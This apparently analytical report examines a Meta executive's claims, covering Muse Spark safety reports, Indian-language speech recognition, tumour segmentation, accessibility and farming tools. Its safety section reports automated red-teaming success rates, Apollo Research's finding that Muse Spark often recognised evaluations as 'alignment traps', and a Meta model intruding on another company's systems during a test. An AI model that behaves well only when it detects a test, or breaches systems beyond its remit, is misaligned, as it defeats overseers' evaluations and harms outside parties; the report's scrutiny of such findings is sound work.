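Meta stressed that Meta AI couldn't yet act through users' connected accounts, so the agent tests were a baseline for future products. That was reasonable in April. Five months later, Meta launched the Muse agent, which can read email and buy things, and the agent test results became some of the most important safety results Meta publishes. Newer models may do better, but users can't know without updated figures.

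Safeguards also lead to more refusals of harmless questions. The bare model refused 11% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, while Meta AI in its default mode refused 30.3%. It may refuse someone who asks how to secure her home network. Meta deserves credit for publishing a figure that makes its product look worse.

The report is weakest on the kind of failure that Reuters had exposed. Meta tested Meta AI in many languages and different media against its content policies, which cover child safety. It said the system met its standards, which Meta set itself, but it chose not to "provide quantitative results". So readers can find out how often Muse Spark flattered its testers, but not how often Meta AI had an inappropriate conversation with a child. They would need to see the rules as well as the results, because the failure Reuters exposed in 2025 was in the rules themselves.

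### Who did the testing?

Meta did most of the testing, often with AI. In one test, another language model tried over several messages to make Muse Spark break Meta's content rules, adjusting its approach as it went. Muse Spark did worse than the two competing models: the attempts succeeded 44.6% of the time against it, 37.6% against GPT-5.4 and 31.7% against Claude Opus 4.6. The test supports Wang's claim that Meta uses AI in its checks.

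A team of outside human testers also took part and found a handful of ways around the safeguards, most of which Meta fixed before the launch. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*, Meta also used PropensityBench, a set of high-stakes scenarios developed by researchers at the university and at Scale AI. Meta's stake in Scale makes this test less independent than the others.

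The most important outside finding came from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception. Apollo found that Muse Spark treated scenarios as possible tests more often than any other model it had examined. Muse Spark often described the scenarios as "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should therefore be honest. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the results may not predict how it will behave with real users.

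Meta found that Muse Spark mentioned that it might be in a test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2% from Meta's internal benchmarks. The public tests may have been easier to recognise because their questions were available online. Meta then looked at 20 evaluations and found signs that this awareness had changed the model's behaviour in three of them. None of the three involved dangerous abilities or affected the decision to release the model.

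That is fairly reassuring, but Meta also admitted that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make the whole evaluation look credible. On release day, Meta had written more confidently that its evaluations "confirm" that Muse Spark lacked the autonomy to pose a loss-of-control risk. The report's wording is better because behavioural tests can't rule out a model capable of gaming them.

Under the framework, Wang, as chief AI officer, and the director of alignment and risk, who works under him, decide how risky a model is, and either can approve its release. Other teams review the assessment and Meta's board has general oversight, but Wang's job is also to catch up with OpenAI and Google, which gives him a reason to release models quickly. An outside body with the power to delay a release would be a stronger check.

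After releasing a model, Meta uses automated systems to monitor live conversations for unexpected problems, as Wang said it could. It also tested early versions of Muse Spark on a small percentage of users before the launch, and promised to report any relevant incidents from such trials of future models. Outsiders would learn much more about the monitoring from those reports than from Meta's assurance that it takes place.

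### Later models and looser rules

Meta kept publishing safety documents as it released new models. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, from June, covers the mode in which several agents work on one problem. It found that the extra reasoning didn't move the model into a higher risk category. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* includes some unusual new tests, such as whether the model acknowledges its own earlier misbehaviour. Meta also interviewed the model about its training, before and during its deployment. The answers are hard to interpret, since a model may just produce what such an interview usually contains. But the tests fit Wang's claim that Meta was looking for new risks.

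Safety testing has delayed at least one feature, the highest reasoning setting of Muse Spark 1.3. Meta had a commercial reason to release it sooner, because the setting improved the model's score.

Meta published a model card for Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on 12 October, the day it released them. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta again couldn't rule out a high risk of chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, and again rated the risk with safeguards as moderate or lower. Meta trained the models not to share private information without permission and advised people to confirm any action that can't be undone. In the card, Meta also acknowledged biased or inaccurate answers, mistakes in long chains of reasoning, and performance that varies by language.

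Meta called Muse Wonder its "most aligned model to date" but said a full report with additional safety evaluations would come "soon". So customers could use Muse Wonder before they could read the full evidence for that claim. Meta's framework promises a report "in a timely manner" for each new frontier model, which is too vague to be a deadline. A promise to publish on the day of release would be easy to check, and would give Meta a reason to finish the report first.

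Most leading developers have a framework of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Meta wrote its first after signing international safety commitments in May 2024. Unlike the first, the current version covers loss of control and commits Meta to publishing safety reports.

It is also less strict in one respect. Under the first version, Meta would "stop development" if a model reached the highest risk level and the company couldn't reduce the danger. The equivalent sentence no longer contains those words, and the measure for this level is now "Develop with Mitigations". Meta may still continue only if the risks are "within acceptable levels", so it might have to stop anyway. But Meta decides what is acceptable, and if a competitor were ahead, it would be easier for Meta to judge the risks acceptable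 than to override a clear instruction to stop.

European law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In July, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, evaluated Meta's summary for Muse Spark, which Meta had last updated three months after releasing the model. The lab gave the summary 72 out of 100 for transparency and 48 for usefulness, with 35 for accessibility. Even a summary that contains the right information won't help people learn whether Meta trained the model on their photographs if they can't find or use it.

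### When something went wrong

In a statement to news organisations on 5 August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had intruded on another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Meta said that Irregular, an outside company that runs such tests for it, had made a mistake in setting up the test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) adds that Meta was still investigating, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently had similar incidents. Meta's statement referred only to "one of our models", but The Information, citing unnamed sources, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had released in July.

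Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, saw the incidents as a warning about much more powerful AI. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes Aguirre asking "what on Earth makes Meta think" that anyone could control such a system. A testing company's mistake doesn't prove that nobody could, but it shows that safety tests can be dangerous and that companies need to contain a model before they know exactly what it can do.

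Meta says in its framework that it will promptly update a model's safety report if an event such as a major incident materially changes its assessment of the risk. A press statement is a poor substitute because it leaves out whether the incident changed Meta's view of what the model can do. If Meta decided the incident didn't change its assessment, it could publish its reasons.

In September, the public learned from the press about a security flaw in the Muse agent. According to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), the flaw could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine. An outside researcher had found it and reported it to Meta through its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting such problems. Companies often have a good reason to keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it, since publicity could help attackers,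 but people who had connected their bank accounts to Muse would have had reason to want to know.

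## How well does Meta's AI handle India's languages?

India's constitution recognises 22 languages, and people there speak many others, often mixed with English in the same sentence. Wang's claims about language were among the most specific in his speech, ranging from a feature already on Instagram to a forecast about every spoken language.

### Translated Reels

Wang said that Indian creators use Meta's AI to "automatically translate reels into the language of the person watching". Creators have to request the dubbing. Gulf News' *Instagram and Facebook Reels get Hindi voice translations with Meta AI* explains that they tap "Translate your voice with Meta AI" when uploading a video, choose a language such as Hindi and preview the result. The AI can also match the speaker's lips to the new words, and viewers can turn the translation off. Any public Instagram account can use the feature, but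 Facebook creators need at least 1,000 followers.

The preview helps creators check the dubbing only if they understand the new language. A Tamil cook who doesn't know Hindi wouldn't notice if a teaspoon of chilli became a tablespoon in the Hindi version.

Hindi was the obvious Indian language to start with. In the 2011 census, 43.63% of the population gave Hindi or one of its dialects as their first language, according to *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (2026), a set of Hindi speech tests. More than half the population had a different first language. Gulf News expected Tamil and Bengali to follow Hindi, and noted that YouTube already offered audio tracks in more than 20 languages.

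### How Omnilingual turns speech into text

Meta published its Omnilingual automatic speech recognition (ASR) models in November 2025, three months before the summit. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work.

In each model, an encoder converts a recording into lists of numbers, one list for every 20 milliseconds, that represent the sound at that moment and its context. A decoder turns these numbers into text. In the most accurate models, the decoder produces one character at a time from a set of 9,812 symbols that cover the scripts of all the languages. Users can specify the language and script, which helps with languages such as Urdu that people write in more than one script.

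The encoder learned from 4.3 million hours of speech without transcripts. The training software hid short stretches of each recording, and the model had to pick the missing piece from 101 options. To do this well, it had to learn which sounds tend to occur together, much as a person can guess a word drowned out by a slamming door. The researchers then trained the encoder and decoder together on more than 120,000 hours of speech with transcripts.

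For many rare languages, no such transcripts existed, so Meta paid for new recordings in 348 languages. It worked with local organisations to recruit native speakers, aiming for ten per language. Each was to talk for an hour in response to questions such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many acquaintances.

The transcripts were harder to get because some people spoke their language fluently but weren't comfortable writing it. Typists wrote the transcripts for them or digitised handwritten notes. Other speakers checked samples from 206 languages and helped the researchers find recordings or texts filed under the wrong language in 20 of those languages.

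### Counting the errors

Keren and colleagues mostly measure accuracy by character error rate. They compare the model's text with a correct transcript and count the smallest number of changes that would make them match:

Character error rate = (wrong + missing + extra characters) ÷ characters in the correct transcript

A real Hindi example comes from Josh Talks' *How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?* (2026), a draft report by an Indian online platform that collects speech recordings. Amazon's system and one from the Indian company Sarvam AI both made the same mistake in this phrase:

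| | Hindi | Pronunciation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript | बस सवाल करती नहीं है | *bas savaal karti nahin hai* |
| What both systems wrote | पर सवाल करती नहीं है | *par savaal karti nahin hai* |

The correct phrase has 20 characters, counting each vowel sign and space as one. Two are wrong, so the character error rate is 2 ÷ 20, or 10%. One of the five words is wrong, so the word error rate is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%.

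The mistake changes the meaning. In the full sentence, the speaker says roughly that a family doesn't just ask questions but raises objections. With *par* in place of *bas*, the first half becomes something like "doesn't ask questions about the family". Yet this transcript would barely meet Keren and colleagues' standard for acceptable quality, a character error rate of no more than 10%.

### What "more than 1,600 languages" means

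Meta's largest model met that standard in 1,237 (78%) of the 1,570 languages that the researchers grouped by family. Meta gives the same percentage on its website. The model did slightly better than average on the Dravidian family, which includes Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam, meeting the standard in 18 of 22 languages. It also met the standard in 154 of 209 Indo-European languages, but that group includes English and Russian as well as Hindi and Bengali, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model handles India's languages.

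The results depend heavily on how much transcribed speech the model had for each language. About 95% of languages with at least ten hours met the standard. Among those with less than ten hours, 36% (195 of 546) met it, and the average error rate was 18%.

The test recordings also make the headline figure better than it would be in everyday use. More than 1,000 of the languages appear in an earlier Meta collection of clean, mostly religious recordings, with a handful of speakers per language. On the natural, often noisy speech that Meta collected for this project, the average error rate for newly added languages was 22.6%.

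Wang's number is therefore accurate as a count of languages the model accepts, but the model doesn't handle all of them well. Its range is still impressive. CIOL's *Meta’s Omnilingual ASR Covers 1,600 Languages, Including Rare Indian Dialects* lists Hindi, Marathi, Malayalam, Telugu, Punjabi and Urdu among the supported languages, along with Kui, Chhattisgarhi, Maithili, Bagheli, Mahasu Pahari, Awadhi and Rajbanshi. More than 500 of the world's languages had no speech recognition before Omnilingual. Even a poor transcript could let their speakers search hours of recorded folk tales for a particular name.

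### Adding a language with a few examples

Wang said the models can adapt to a new language "with just a few audio samples". He did not mention that each sample needs a transcript, so this method can't help people whose language has no standard written form.

Meta trained a separate version of the model for this purpose. In each training exercise, the model received several recordings with transcripts from one language, then transcribed a new recording in that language. By practicing on many languages, it learned to work out spelling from the examples. When a user supplies examples from an unfamiliar language, the model uses them as input without changing its weights.

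To test this, the researchers left 32 languages out of the training. The better of two ordinary models had an average character error rate of 26.3% on them, and the special version, with ten examples, had 14.4%. German was one of the 32. For *was kommt als nächstes* ("what comes next"), an ordinary model wrote *vas komt als nekstes*, while the special version wrote *was komt als nächstes*. It had learned the German use of *w* and *ä* from the examples, and its only error was a missing *m*.

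This is real progress, but an error rate of 14.4% means that about one character in seven is wrong. If the errors were spread evenly, more than half of five-letter words would contain at least one.

A community with five to ten hours of transcribed speech can do better by training one of Meta's small models further on its own language. The researchers tried this with 11 languages, and in six the smallest specialised model beat Meta's largest general one. The training took only an hour but used 32 graphics processors, so a village archive would probably need a university's help.

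### Indian systems and real conversations

Indian developers have concentrated on fewer languages. AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, makes the open-source speech model IndicConformer, and Sarvam AI sells access to one called Saaras. Both cover all 22 constitutionally recognised languages, while *Shrutam 2*, another Indian speech model, supports 12. Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology programme, has funded some of AI4Bharat's work.

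*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison with Meta. Its benchmark contains 536 hours of unscripted phone conversations from 36,691 people in 15 languages. Many contributors used cheap phones and poor connections, as many of Meta's Indian users presumably do.

The benchmark uses word error rate but accepts different spellings. Sarvam AI's *Evaluating Indian Language ASR* explains that the standard measures work better for English than for Indian languages because most English words have one accepted spelling. When a Hindi speaker says the English word "use", for example, a transcriber might write it in Latin letters or in either of two Hindi spellings. A system shouldn't lose points for choosing a different form from the transcriber's.

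These are some of the word error rates from Josh Talks' August 2026 update. Lower is better, and Bhogale and colleagues treat 20% as a rough limit for practical use.

| Language | Meta Omnilingual (largest) | AI4Bharat IndicConformer | Sarvam Saaras v3 | Google Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 9.6% | 6.5% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Urdu | 14.8% | 8.0% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Bengali | 20.9% | 9.5% | 5.2% | 6.6% |
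| Chhattisgarhi | 20.7% | 24.5% | 14.0% | 13.4% |
| Bhojpuri | 26.3% | 30.3% | 17.9% | 15.3% |
| Tamil | 40.6% | 16.2% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Malayalam | 48.7% | 28.2% | 12.2% | 16.3% |
| Telugu | 48.7% | 20.0% | 13.5% | 18.3% |
| Odia | 72.3% | 13.1% | 11.1% | 17.9% |

Meta's model is usable in Hindi and Urdu, the only two of the update's 14 languages in which its error rate is below 20%. Sarvam's Saaras v3 and Gemini 3 Pro are below 20% in all 14. If a shopkeeper dictated a 20-word order in Tamil, Meta's model would make about eight mistakes and Sarvam's would make two.

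The Dravidian results look much worse than those in Meta's paper, where the family's average character error rate was 7.3%. The two sets of results are compatible, because one wrong character makes a whole word wrong and Dravidian languages have many long words. If 7.3% of characters were wrong and the errors were evenly spread, about 32% of five-character words and 60% of 12-character words would contain a mistake. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers these figures, while noisy phone lines raise them.

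AI4Bharat's model had an advantage in this test because some of the benchmark's authors, who work at the institute that produced it, used it to draft the first transcripts in four languages, including Odia and Urdu. Native speakers checked the drafts repeatedly, but some of its transcription patterns may have remained. This advantage can't explain why Google's model also did far better than Meta's in Odia. Meta's error rate in Odia is so high that its model may sometimes have written in the wrong script, a common problem when a system isn't given the language in advance.

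Meta's model beat IndicConformer, but not Saaras, on Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi, two varieties that the Indian census classifies under Hindi. But in Maithili, which only the April version of the benchmark covers, it got 48.2% of words wrong, about twice as many as IndicConformer.

An average for a language can also hide large local differences. Bhogale and colleagues found error rates of 55% to 65% for Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu, in southern India. These speakers may need speech technology more than most, since many of their neighbours speak a different language.

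Speech that mixes languages causes stranger mistakes. In one Hindi sentence, a model from the American company ElevenLabs replaced the English word "hygiene" with the Korean word for "environment". *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* argues that existing tests contain too little mixed speech to measure such problems fairly. *Indic DiarBench* (Mehendale, Mehndiratta and colleagues, 2026) adds 108 hours of conversations in all 22 of India's recognised languages, including dialects, mixed-in English and people talking over one another.

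The Indian systems also have plenty of room to improve. In *Vimarsha*, Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems on controlled recordings and on difficult audio from online videos. IndicConformer and Saaras got roughly 10% to 15% of words wrong on the controlled recordings and 27% to 34% on the videos. Some of the researchers work for Sarvam. The study didn't include a Meta model, so it doesn't show whether Omnilingual handles noise better or worse.

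### Datasets in ten languages

Wang said Meta was providing datasets in "10 major Indian languages" through AIKosh. These could help Indian developers more than another model would, because good training data is one reason the Indian systems do well. According to Digital Watch, he said the datasets would help people build AI that understands both Indian languages and Indian context. He didn't name the languages or say whether the datasets contained speech or text.

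The usefulness of Meta's data would depend on which languages and kinds of speech it covers. Ten hours of transcribed Bodo, one of the two hardest languages for every system in the *Vimarsha* tests, could help a great deal, but the same amount of Hindi would add almost nothing to what developers already have. By choosing "major" languages, Meta probably left out those that need data most. Recordings of dialects or mixed speech would be valuable even in Hindi.

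### Muse Voice Transcribe

On 2 September 2026 the Indian press reported on a newer speech model, Muse Voice Transcribe. Meta trained it on more than 70 languages and had validated 25 at launch, including five from India, according to IANS's *Meta launches 'Muse Voice Transcribe' with native support for five Indian languages* (2026). Punjabi Jagran's *ਬੋਲਦੇ ਹੀ ਟੈਸਟ ’ਚ ਬਦਲ ਜਾਵੇਗੀ ਆਵਾਜ਼* (2026) lists the five as Hindi, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam. Punjabi, Bengali and Marathi are not among them.

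The model transcribes while someone is still talking. It processes sound in 80-millisecond pieces, and after each piece it either writes some text or waits for more sound. Waiting usually makes the text more accurate but slower to appear, so the model waits longer for difficult words. Meta trained it to balance accuracy and speed using reinforcement learning, with a reward for accuracy multiplied by a reward for speed, so a very fast transcript full of mistakes gets a low reward, as does a perfect one that arrives too late.

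Muse Voice Transcribe can also distinguish more than 20 speakers and follow a person who switches languages. Meta said it ranked first on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for live transcription on 1 September. But an overall rank doesn't measure how well it understands Tamil. Error rates for each language would be especially useful because four of the five Indian languages are Dravidian, the family in which Omnilingual did badly on phone calls.

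Meta charges $3 for 1,000 minutes of audio, according to DataNorth's *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe*, so a clinic could transcribe a ten-minute appointment for three cents. But because the new model doesn't have open weights, the clinic would have to send recordings of its patients to Meta. It could run Omnilingual on its own computers instead, though the transcripts would be worse in most Indian languages.

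### Can Meta translate every spoken language?

Wang forecast real-time voice translation for "every spoken language on Earth" within a few years. The world has more than 7,000 languages, about 150 of them signed, and Omnilingual recognises speech in fewer than a quarter of the spoken ones. After recognising speech, a typical system has to translate the text and produce speech in the other language. If each of these three steps worked for 90% of sentences, and failures were independent, all three would work for only about 73%.

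The second step is partly done. Keren and colleagues adapted Omnilingual to translate speech from up to 101 languages, but only into English text. Its translations were nearly as good as those of SeamlessM4T, an earlier Meta system built to translate speech.

Translating between Indian languages is a much larger task. The 22 recognised languages alone form 462 combinations, counting each direction separately. Developers can reduce the number by translating through English, but this loses information. Hindi and Tamil both have polite and familiar words for "you", but English uses the same word for both. When a customer's Hindi is translated into Tamil through English, the system may therefore use the familiar form for an elderly shopkeeper, which would be disrespectful.

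Differences in word order also make live translation harder. The Hindi word *kal* can mean "yesterday" or "tomorrow", and the verb at the end of the sentence usually shows which. Software that starts translating into English before it reaches the verb may have to guess. Dubbing a Reel avoids this problem because the software has the whole recording before it begins.

Putting live translation into glasses, as Wang suggested, would make the task harder because the glasses would have to pick up speech from across a table in a busy restaurant. Meta has so far used Muse Voice Transcribe in less demanding settings. 9to5Mac's *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe for real-time voice dictation on Mac* describes its use for dictation, where people usually speak close to the microphone. A waiter without glasses would also need to hear the translated reply from a phone or from the wearer's glasses.

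For Hindi and English, Wang's forecast looks reasonable, because the best systems already recognise more than 95% of Hindi words on ordinary phone calls. For most of the world's languages, someone would first have to record hundreds of speakers, have the recordings transcribed and translated, and sometimes agree on how to write the language. Meta took on the first part of that work for 348 languages, but Omnilingual still leaves out more than 5,000 spoken languages.

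## What do the medical, disability, farming and business examples show?

Besides translation and speech recognition, Wang cited five uses of AI in India: a tool that outlines tumours, a service for people with disabilities, a tool that examines leaves, WhatsApp agents for small businesses and software for making ads. He offered them as proof that people were already "getting value" from Meta's AI. The evidence for them ranges from a detailed technical paper on the tumour tool to almost no public record of the leaf tool beyond Wang's one sentence about it.

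### How researchers adapted SAM 3 to medical scans

Image segmentation means deciding which pixels in a picture belong to which object. Doctors do it by hand when they plan radiotherapy. They outline the tumour on a scan so the machine can aim at it, and the healthy organs nearby, called organs at risk, so the beams can avoid them. Some of the cancer may survive if the tumour's outline is too small, and healthy tissue gets unnecessary radiation if it is too large.

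Meta's SAM 3 (Segment Anything Model 3), released in November 2025, outlines objects in ordinary pictures. A user can click on a dog or draw a box around it, or type "dog" to have the model outline every dog it finds. SAM 3 first estimates whether the object is in the picture, then works out where it is. That would be useful in medicine, because the model should outline nothing when a user types "liver tumour" for a scan of a healthy liver.

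The tool Wang mentioned is Onco-Seg, which the transcripts write without the hyphen. In *Onco-Seg*, Makani, Agrawal and Agrawal explain how they built it at Ashoka University and Teleradsol, an Indian company. SAM 3 was trained on photographs, and scans look very different. A CT scan, for example, records how strongly each part of the body absorbs X-rays. The researchers therefore first converted every kind of scan to the brightness range that SAM 3 takes as input.

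Retraining all 848 million of SAM 3's parameters would have taken far more computing power than they needed to use. Instead, they kept the original weights and trained a small correction to some of them, a method called low-rank adaptation:

New weights = W + (B × A)

W is a table of original weights, and B and A are much smaller tables. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. With the researchers' settings, B would have 1,000 rows and 16 columns, and A would have 16 rows and 1,000 columns, so training would have to find only 32,000 numbers. In total, the researchers trained about 42 million parameters, or 5% of the model, using four graphics cards of a type that people also buy for video games. They could do this only because Meta released SAM 3's weights, and they thank the company for doing so.

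Onco-Seg's training data consisted of 98,154 cases from 35 public datasets. More than 70% of the cases were chest X-rays or CT scans showing several organs. A CT scan is a stack of flat slices, so a user can outline a tumour on one slice and have the software continue through the others. The software treats the centre of the first outline as if the user had clicked there on each remaining slice. This could go wrong if an organ bends sharply, because the same point may fall outside the organ on another slice.

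### How well do the outlines match?

Makani and colleagues mainly measure accuracy with the Dice score, which compares the model's outline with an expert's:

Dice = 2 × pixels inside both outlines ÷ (pixels in the expert's outline + pixels in the model's outline)

A score of 1 means that the outlines match perfectly, and 0 means that they don't overlap. Suppose a doctor marks 100 pixels as tumour and the model marks 80, 60 of which the doctor also marked. The score is 2 × 60 ÷ (100 + 80), or about 0.67. The *Onco-Seg* project page calls scores above 0.65 "suitable for clinical decision support", but the model here misses 40% of the tumour and marks 20 pixels of healthy tissue.

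These are Onco-Seg's average scores on ten of its 12 test datasets. The other two also cover polyps and the liver, with similar results.

| What the model outlined | Type of image | Average Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | Ultrasound | 0.752 |
| Polyps in the bowel | Endoscopy | 0.714 |
| Skin lesions | Magnified skin photographs | 0.680 |
| Liver | CT | 0.641 |
| Prostate | MRI | 0.495 |
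| Colon cancer | CT | 0.330 |
| 13 abdominal organs | CT | 0.303 |
| Lung nodules | CT | 0.264 |
| Pancreas | CT | 0.239 |
| Tumours with high metabolic activity | PET-CT | 0.215 |

Even the best result is weaker than it looks, because Onco-Seg did worse on the tumours that doctors most need to outline. It scored 0.807 on benign breast tumours but only 0.638 on malignant ones, which have more irregular edges. The malignant score was below the project page's threshold.

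Wang said that the technology can "segment tumors in the brain", according to The Singju Post. On brain scans used to check its progress during training, Onco-Seg scored 0.85 for the whole tumour but 0.38 for the tumour's core. Wang also said the technology identifies organs at risk. The closest test of that covered 13 abdominal organs, and the average score was 0.303. Unfamiliar scans can't explain all the low scores, because some of the model's training data came from the same collections used to test it on the colon and pancreas.

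Still, Wang had good reason to praise general-purpose models. In August 2026 researchers at Monash University and Alfred Health in Australia published SAT3D, a model for many kinds of tumour based on SAM's design. Their paper, *Beyond One Tumour, One Model*, says that developing a separate model for every tumour, organ and type of scan "was not scalable". PYCAD, a medical imaging company, reports on its blog that SAT3D's average Dice score was 0.672, against 0.676 for nnU-Net, a standard program that developers train separately for each task. These scores show that one model can come very close to specialised software on a range of tumours. They can't be used to rank SAT3D against Onco-Seg, because the two models were tested on different scans.

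Radiotherapy may be a harder test. Doucette, Liao and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Performance of an artificial intelligence foundation model for prostate radiotherapy segmentation* that current general-purpose models were "likely inadequate" for this work and no better than existing methods. When they gave the model a correct outline on every tenth slice instead of every second, the boundary error more than doubled in patients who had not had surgery and rose more than fivefold in those who had. Careful adaptation of the kind Makani and colleagues attempted might improve such results, but it would need testing for each organ.

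### Seconds or hours?

Wang said Onco-Seg could do "in seconds what it takes hours to do manually". That comparison combines two different jobs. When a radiologist clicks on one suspicious spot, Onco-Seg outlines it in less than half a second, but the project page says that outlining a liver by hand takes several minutes, not hours. Outlining more than 30 organs for radiotherapy takes a doctor two to four hours and Onco-Seg two to five minutes, so "minutes instead of hours" would have been accurate.

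But a doctor has to check every outline and correct the bad ones. Suppose drawing 30 organs takes three hours, or six minutes each, and checking an outline takes one minute. If every outline is good, the doctor finishes in 30 minutes and saves 83% of the time. If 20 have to be redrawn from scratch, the job takes two and a half hours and the saving falls to 17%.

The project page advertises "80-90% time savings", which in this example would require almost every outline to be right the first time. That seems very unlikely given the average score of 0.303 on abdominal organs. In their paper, Makani and colleagues say more cautiously that the time saved depends on accuracy and on how a hospital uses the tool. They don't report a trial that timed doctors with and without it. Such a trial should also measure the quality of the final outlines, since a tired doctor might save time by approving a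 bad one.

The project page also describes Onco-Seg as "Clinical Deployment Ready", but the paper calls it a research tool that no regulator has cleared for clinical use. The researchers describe how hospitals could use it but don't name one that does.

Onco-Seg's developers also warn that their training data may not represent every group of patients, which could be a serious problem in India. ThePrint reports that a different cancer tool, iOncology.ai, was right in about 49% of its diagnoses when its developers had trained it mainly on data from Western patients. After they retrained it on about 3,800 cases from a New Delhi hospital, its accuracy rose to about 79%. Onco-Seg outlines tumours rather than diagnosing them, so it might lose less accuracy on Indian patients, but Indian hospitals would have to test it to find out.

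### I-Stem and the 20 million

I-Stem is an Indian company that makes documents, recordings and apps accessible to people with disabilities, especially those with impaired sight or hearing. Wang described its service as "voice-first". GSMA, the trade association for mobile phone operators, helped pay for the service with a grant in April 2024. According to GSMA's *I-Stem*, it works in local languages through WhatsApp and an automated phone line. The phone line could reach people who don't own a smartphone, including many in villages.

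Many blind students use a screen reader, a program that reads text aloud, but it can't read a scanned textbook page because the page is only a picture. To convert the page, software has to recognise the letters, put columns in the right order, mark headings and describe diagrams. Small errors can cause serious problems. For example, if the software turns 3² into 32, a blind student will get the wrong answer and can't look at the original page to see why.

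Wang also mentioned career guidance that takes a person's disability into account. This is harder to judge than a converted page, because good advice depends on the person and on which employers will make adjustments. An adviser could take disability into account and still give bad advice, for example by steering every blind graduate towards call-centre work. Useful evidence would show whether people who used the service found suitable work more often than similar people who didn't.

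Wang said that more than 20 million disabled people in India are "locked out of education, jobs, and digital services", but gave no source. India's 2011 census counted about 26.8 million people with disabilities, so his number is reasonable as a rough count of disabled people. But his claim would mean that about three-quarters of the disabled people in the census were locked out, and the census total isn't evidence of that.

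I-Stem reaches a small part of this group. GSMA reports that I-Stem's mobile app has just over 31,000 users, nearly 9,000 of them women. That is about one user for every 650 people in Wang's figure, not counting anyone who uses only WhatsApp or the phone line. UNDP's *I-Stem* says the company is active in the United States as well as India, so some users may not be Indian.

Meta's role in I-Stem is also smaller than a listener might have assumed. In February 2025, Meta and The Nudge Institute, an Indian nonprofit, gave I-Stem a grant to expand its existing service and try a new one, and WhatsApp carries some of the conversations. UNDP lists Microsoft and UNICEF's innovation fund among the company's past and current partners. Neither Wang nor GSMA says that I-Stem's AI runs on a Meta model, so the example is good evidence that AI can help disabled people but weaker evidence about Meta's AI.

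### What a leaf can reveal

Wang said AgriPoint had used the same technology to segment leaves "to help farmers assess the health of their crops". He didn't say who runs AgriPoint, which crops it covers or how many farmers use it. The name may be wrong, although both transcripts print it the same way. *AI for Economic and Social Good in India* (Carter and Hermansen, 2026), a Linux Foundation report that Meta commissioned for the month of the summit, describes several uses of AI in Indian farming, but AgriPoint isn't among them.

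The idea is sound, because software has to separate a leaf from everything around it before it can measure how much of the leaf is brown. Suppose a leaf covers 10,000 pixels in a photograph and 1,500 of them are brown, so 15% of it looks unhealthy. If the outline also takes in 2,000 pixels of brown soil, the software will count 3,500 brown pixels out of 12,000 and report 29%, and the farmer might spray a crop that doesn't need it.

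*Leaf Only SAM* (2023) found that a system built on the first version of Meta's model could outline potato leaves fairly well without any training on potatoes. Its precision (the share of what it marked that was correct) and recall (the share of the leaves it found) were just over 10% lower than those of a model trained for the task. The lower accuracy could be acceptable for a minor crop, since nobody would have to label thousands of pictures first.

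Finding disease on the leaf is harder. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) say in *EMSAM* that the unadapted model does not perform well on plant disease, where spots often have blurred edges. *Effective segmentation of grape leaves using segment anything model 2* (2025), presented at a conference in Pune, however, concludes that SAM 2 saves much of the labour of checking for signs of stress by hand. SAM 3 may do better still. Maurya and Pathak (2026), in *Evaluating SAM3 and Conventional Image Processing Method for Potato Canopy Cover Estimation*, tested it on a simpler sign of crop health, the share of the ground that leaves cover.

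An outline also can't show a farmer what is wrong, because leaves may turn yellow from disease, drought or a lack of nitrogen. To identify the cause, Plantix, an app that diagnoses crop problems from photographs, needs further training on labelled pictures. GSMA's *Detecting and managing crop pests and diseases with AI* explains that crop scientists label each picture with the crop and the pest or disease. Plantix began with 30 combinations of crop and problem and now covers nearly 800.

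Plantix also has some of the field evidence that AgriPoint lacks. FAO's *Plantix Crop Doctor* cites a survey in which 57% of users said they had learned more about farming, 20% had increased production and 17% had increased their income. Those figures would be more convincing if they were compared with figures for similar farmers without the app, since good rain can also raise production. But they suggest that far more people learn something from such an app than increase their income because of it.

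One reason, *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) argues, is that a diagnosis doesn't pay for the treatment. A farmer who learns that her potatoes have blight may still be unable to afford the spray that would save them.

### A shop's agent on WhatsApp

The business examples are different because Meta makes the products itself. Wang said that small businesses talk to customers through WhatsApp agents "that they create in 10 minutes on their phones". WhatsApp launched Meta Business Agent in India on 8 July 2026, more than four months after the speech, according to India TV News' *WhatsApp launches Meta Business Agent in India* (2026). Wang may have been talking about an earlier version or a trial. The agent answers customers automatically, supports sales and helps owners manage their conversations. WhatsApp also began to let people search for businesses inside the app.

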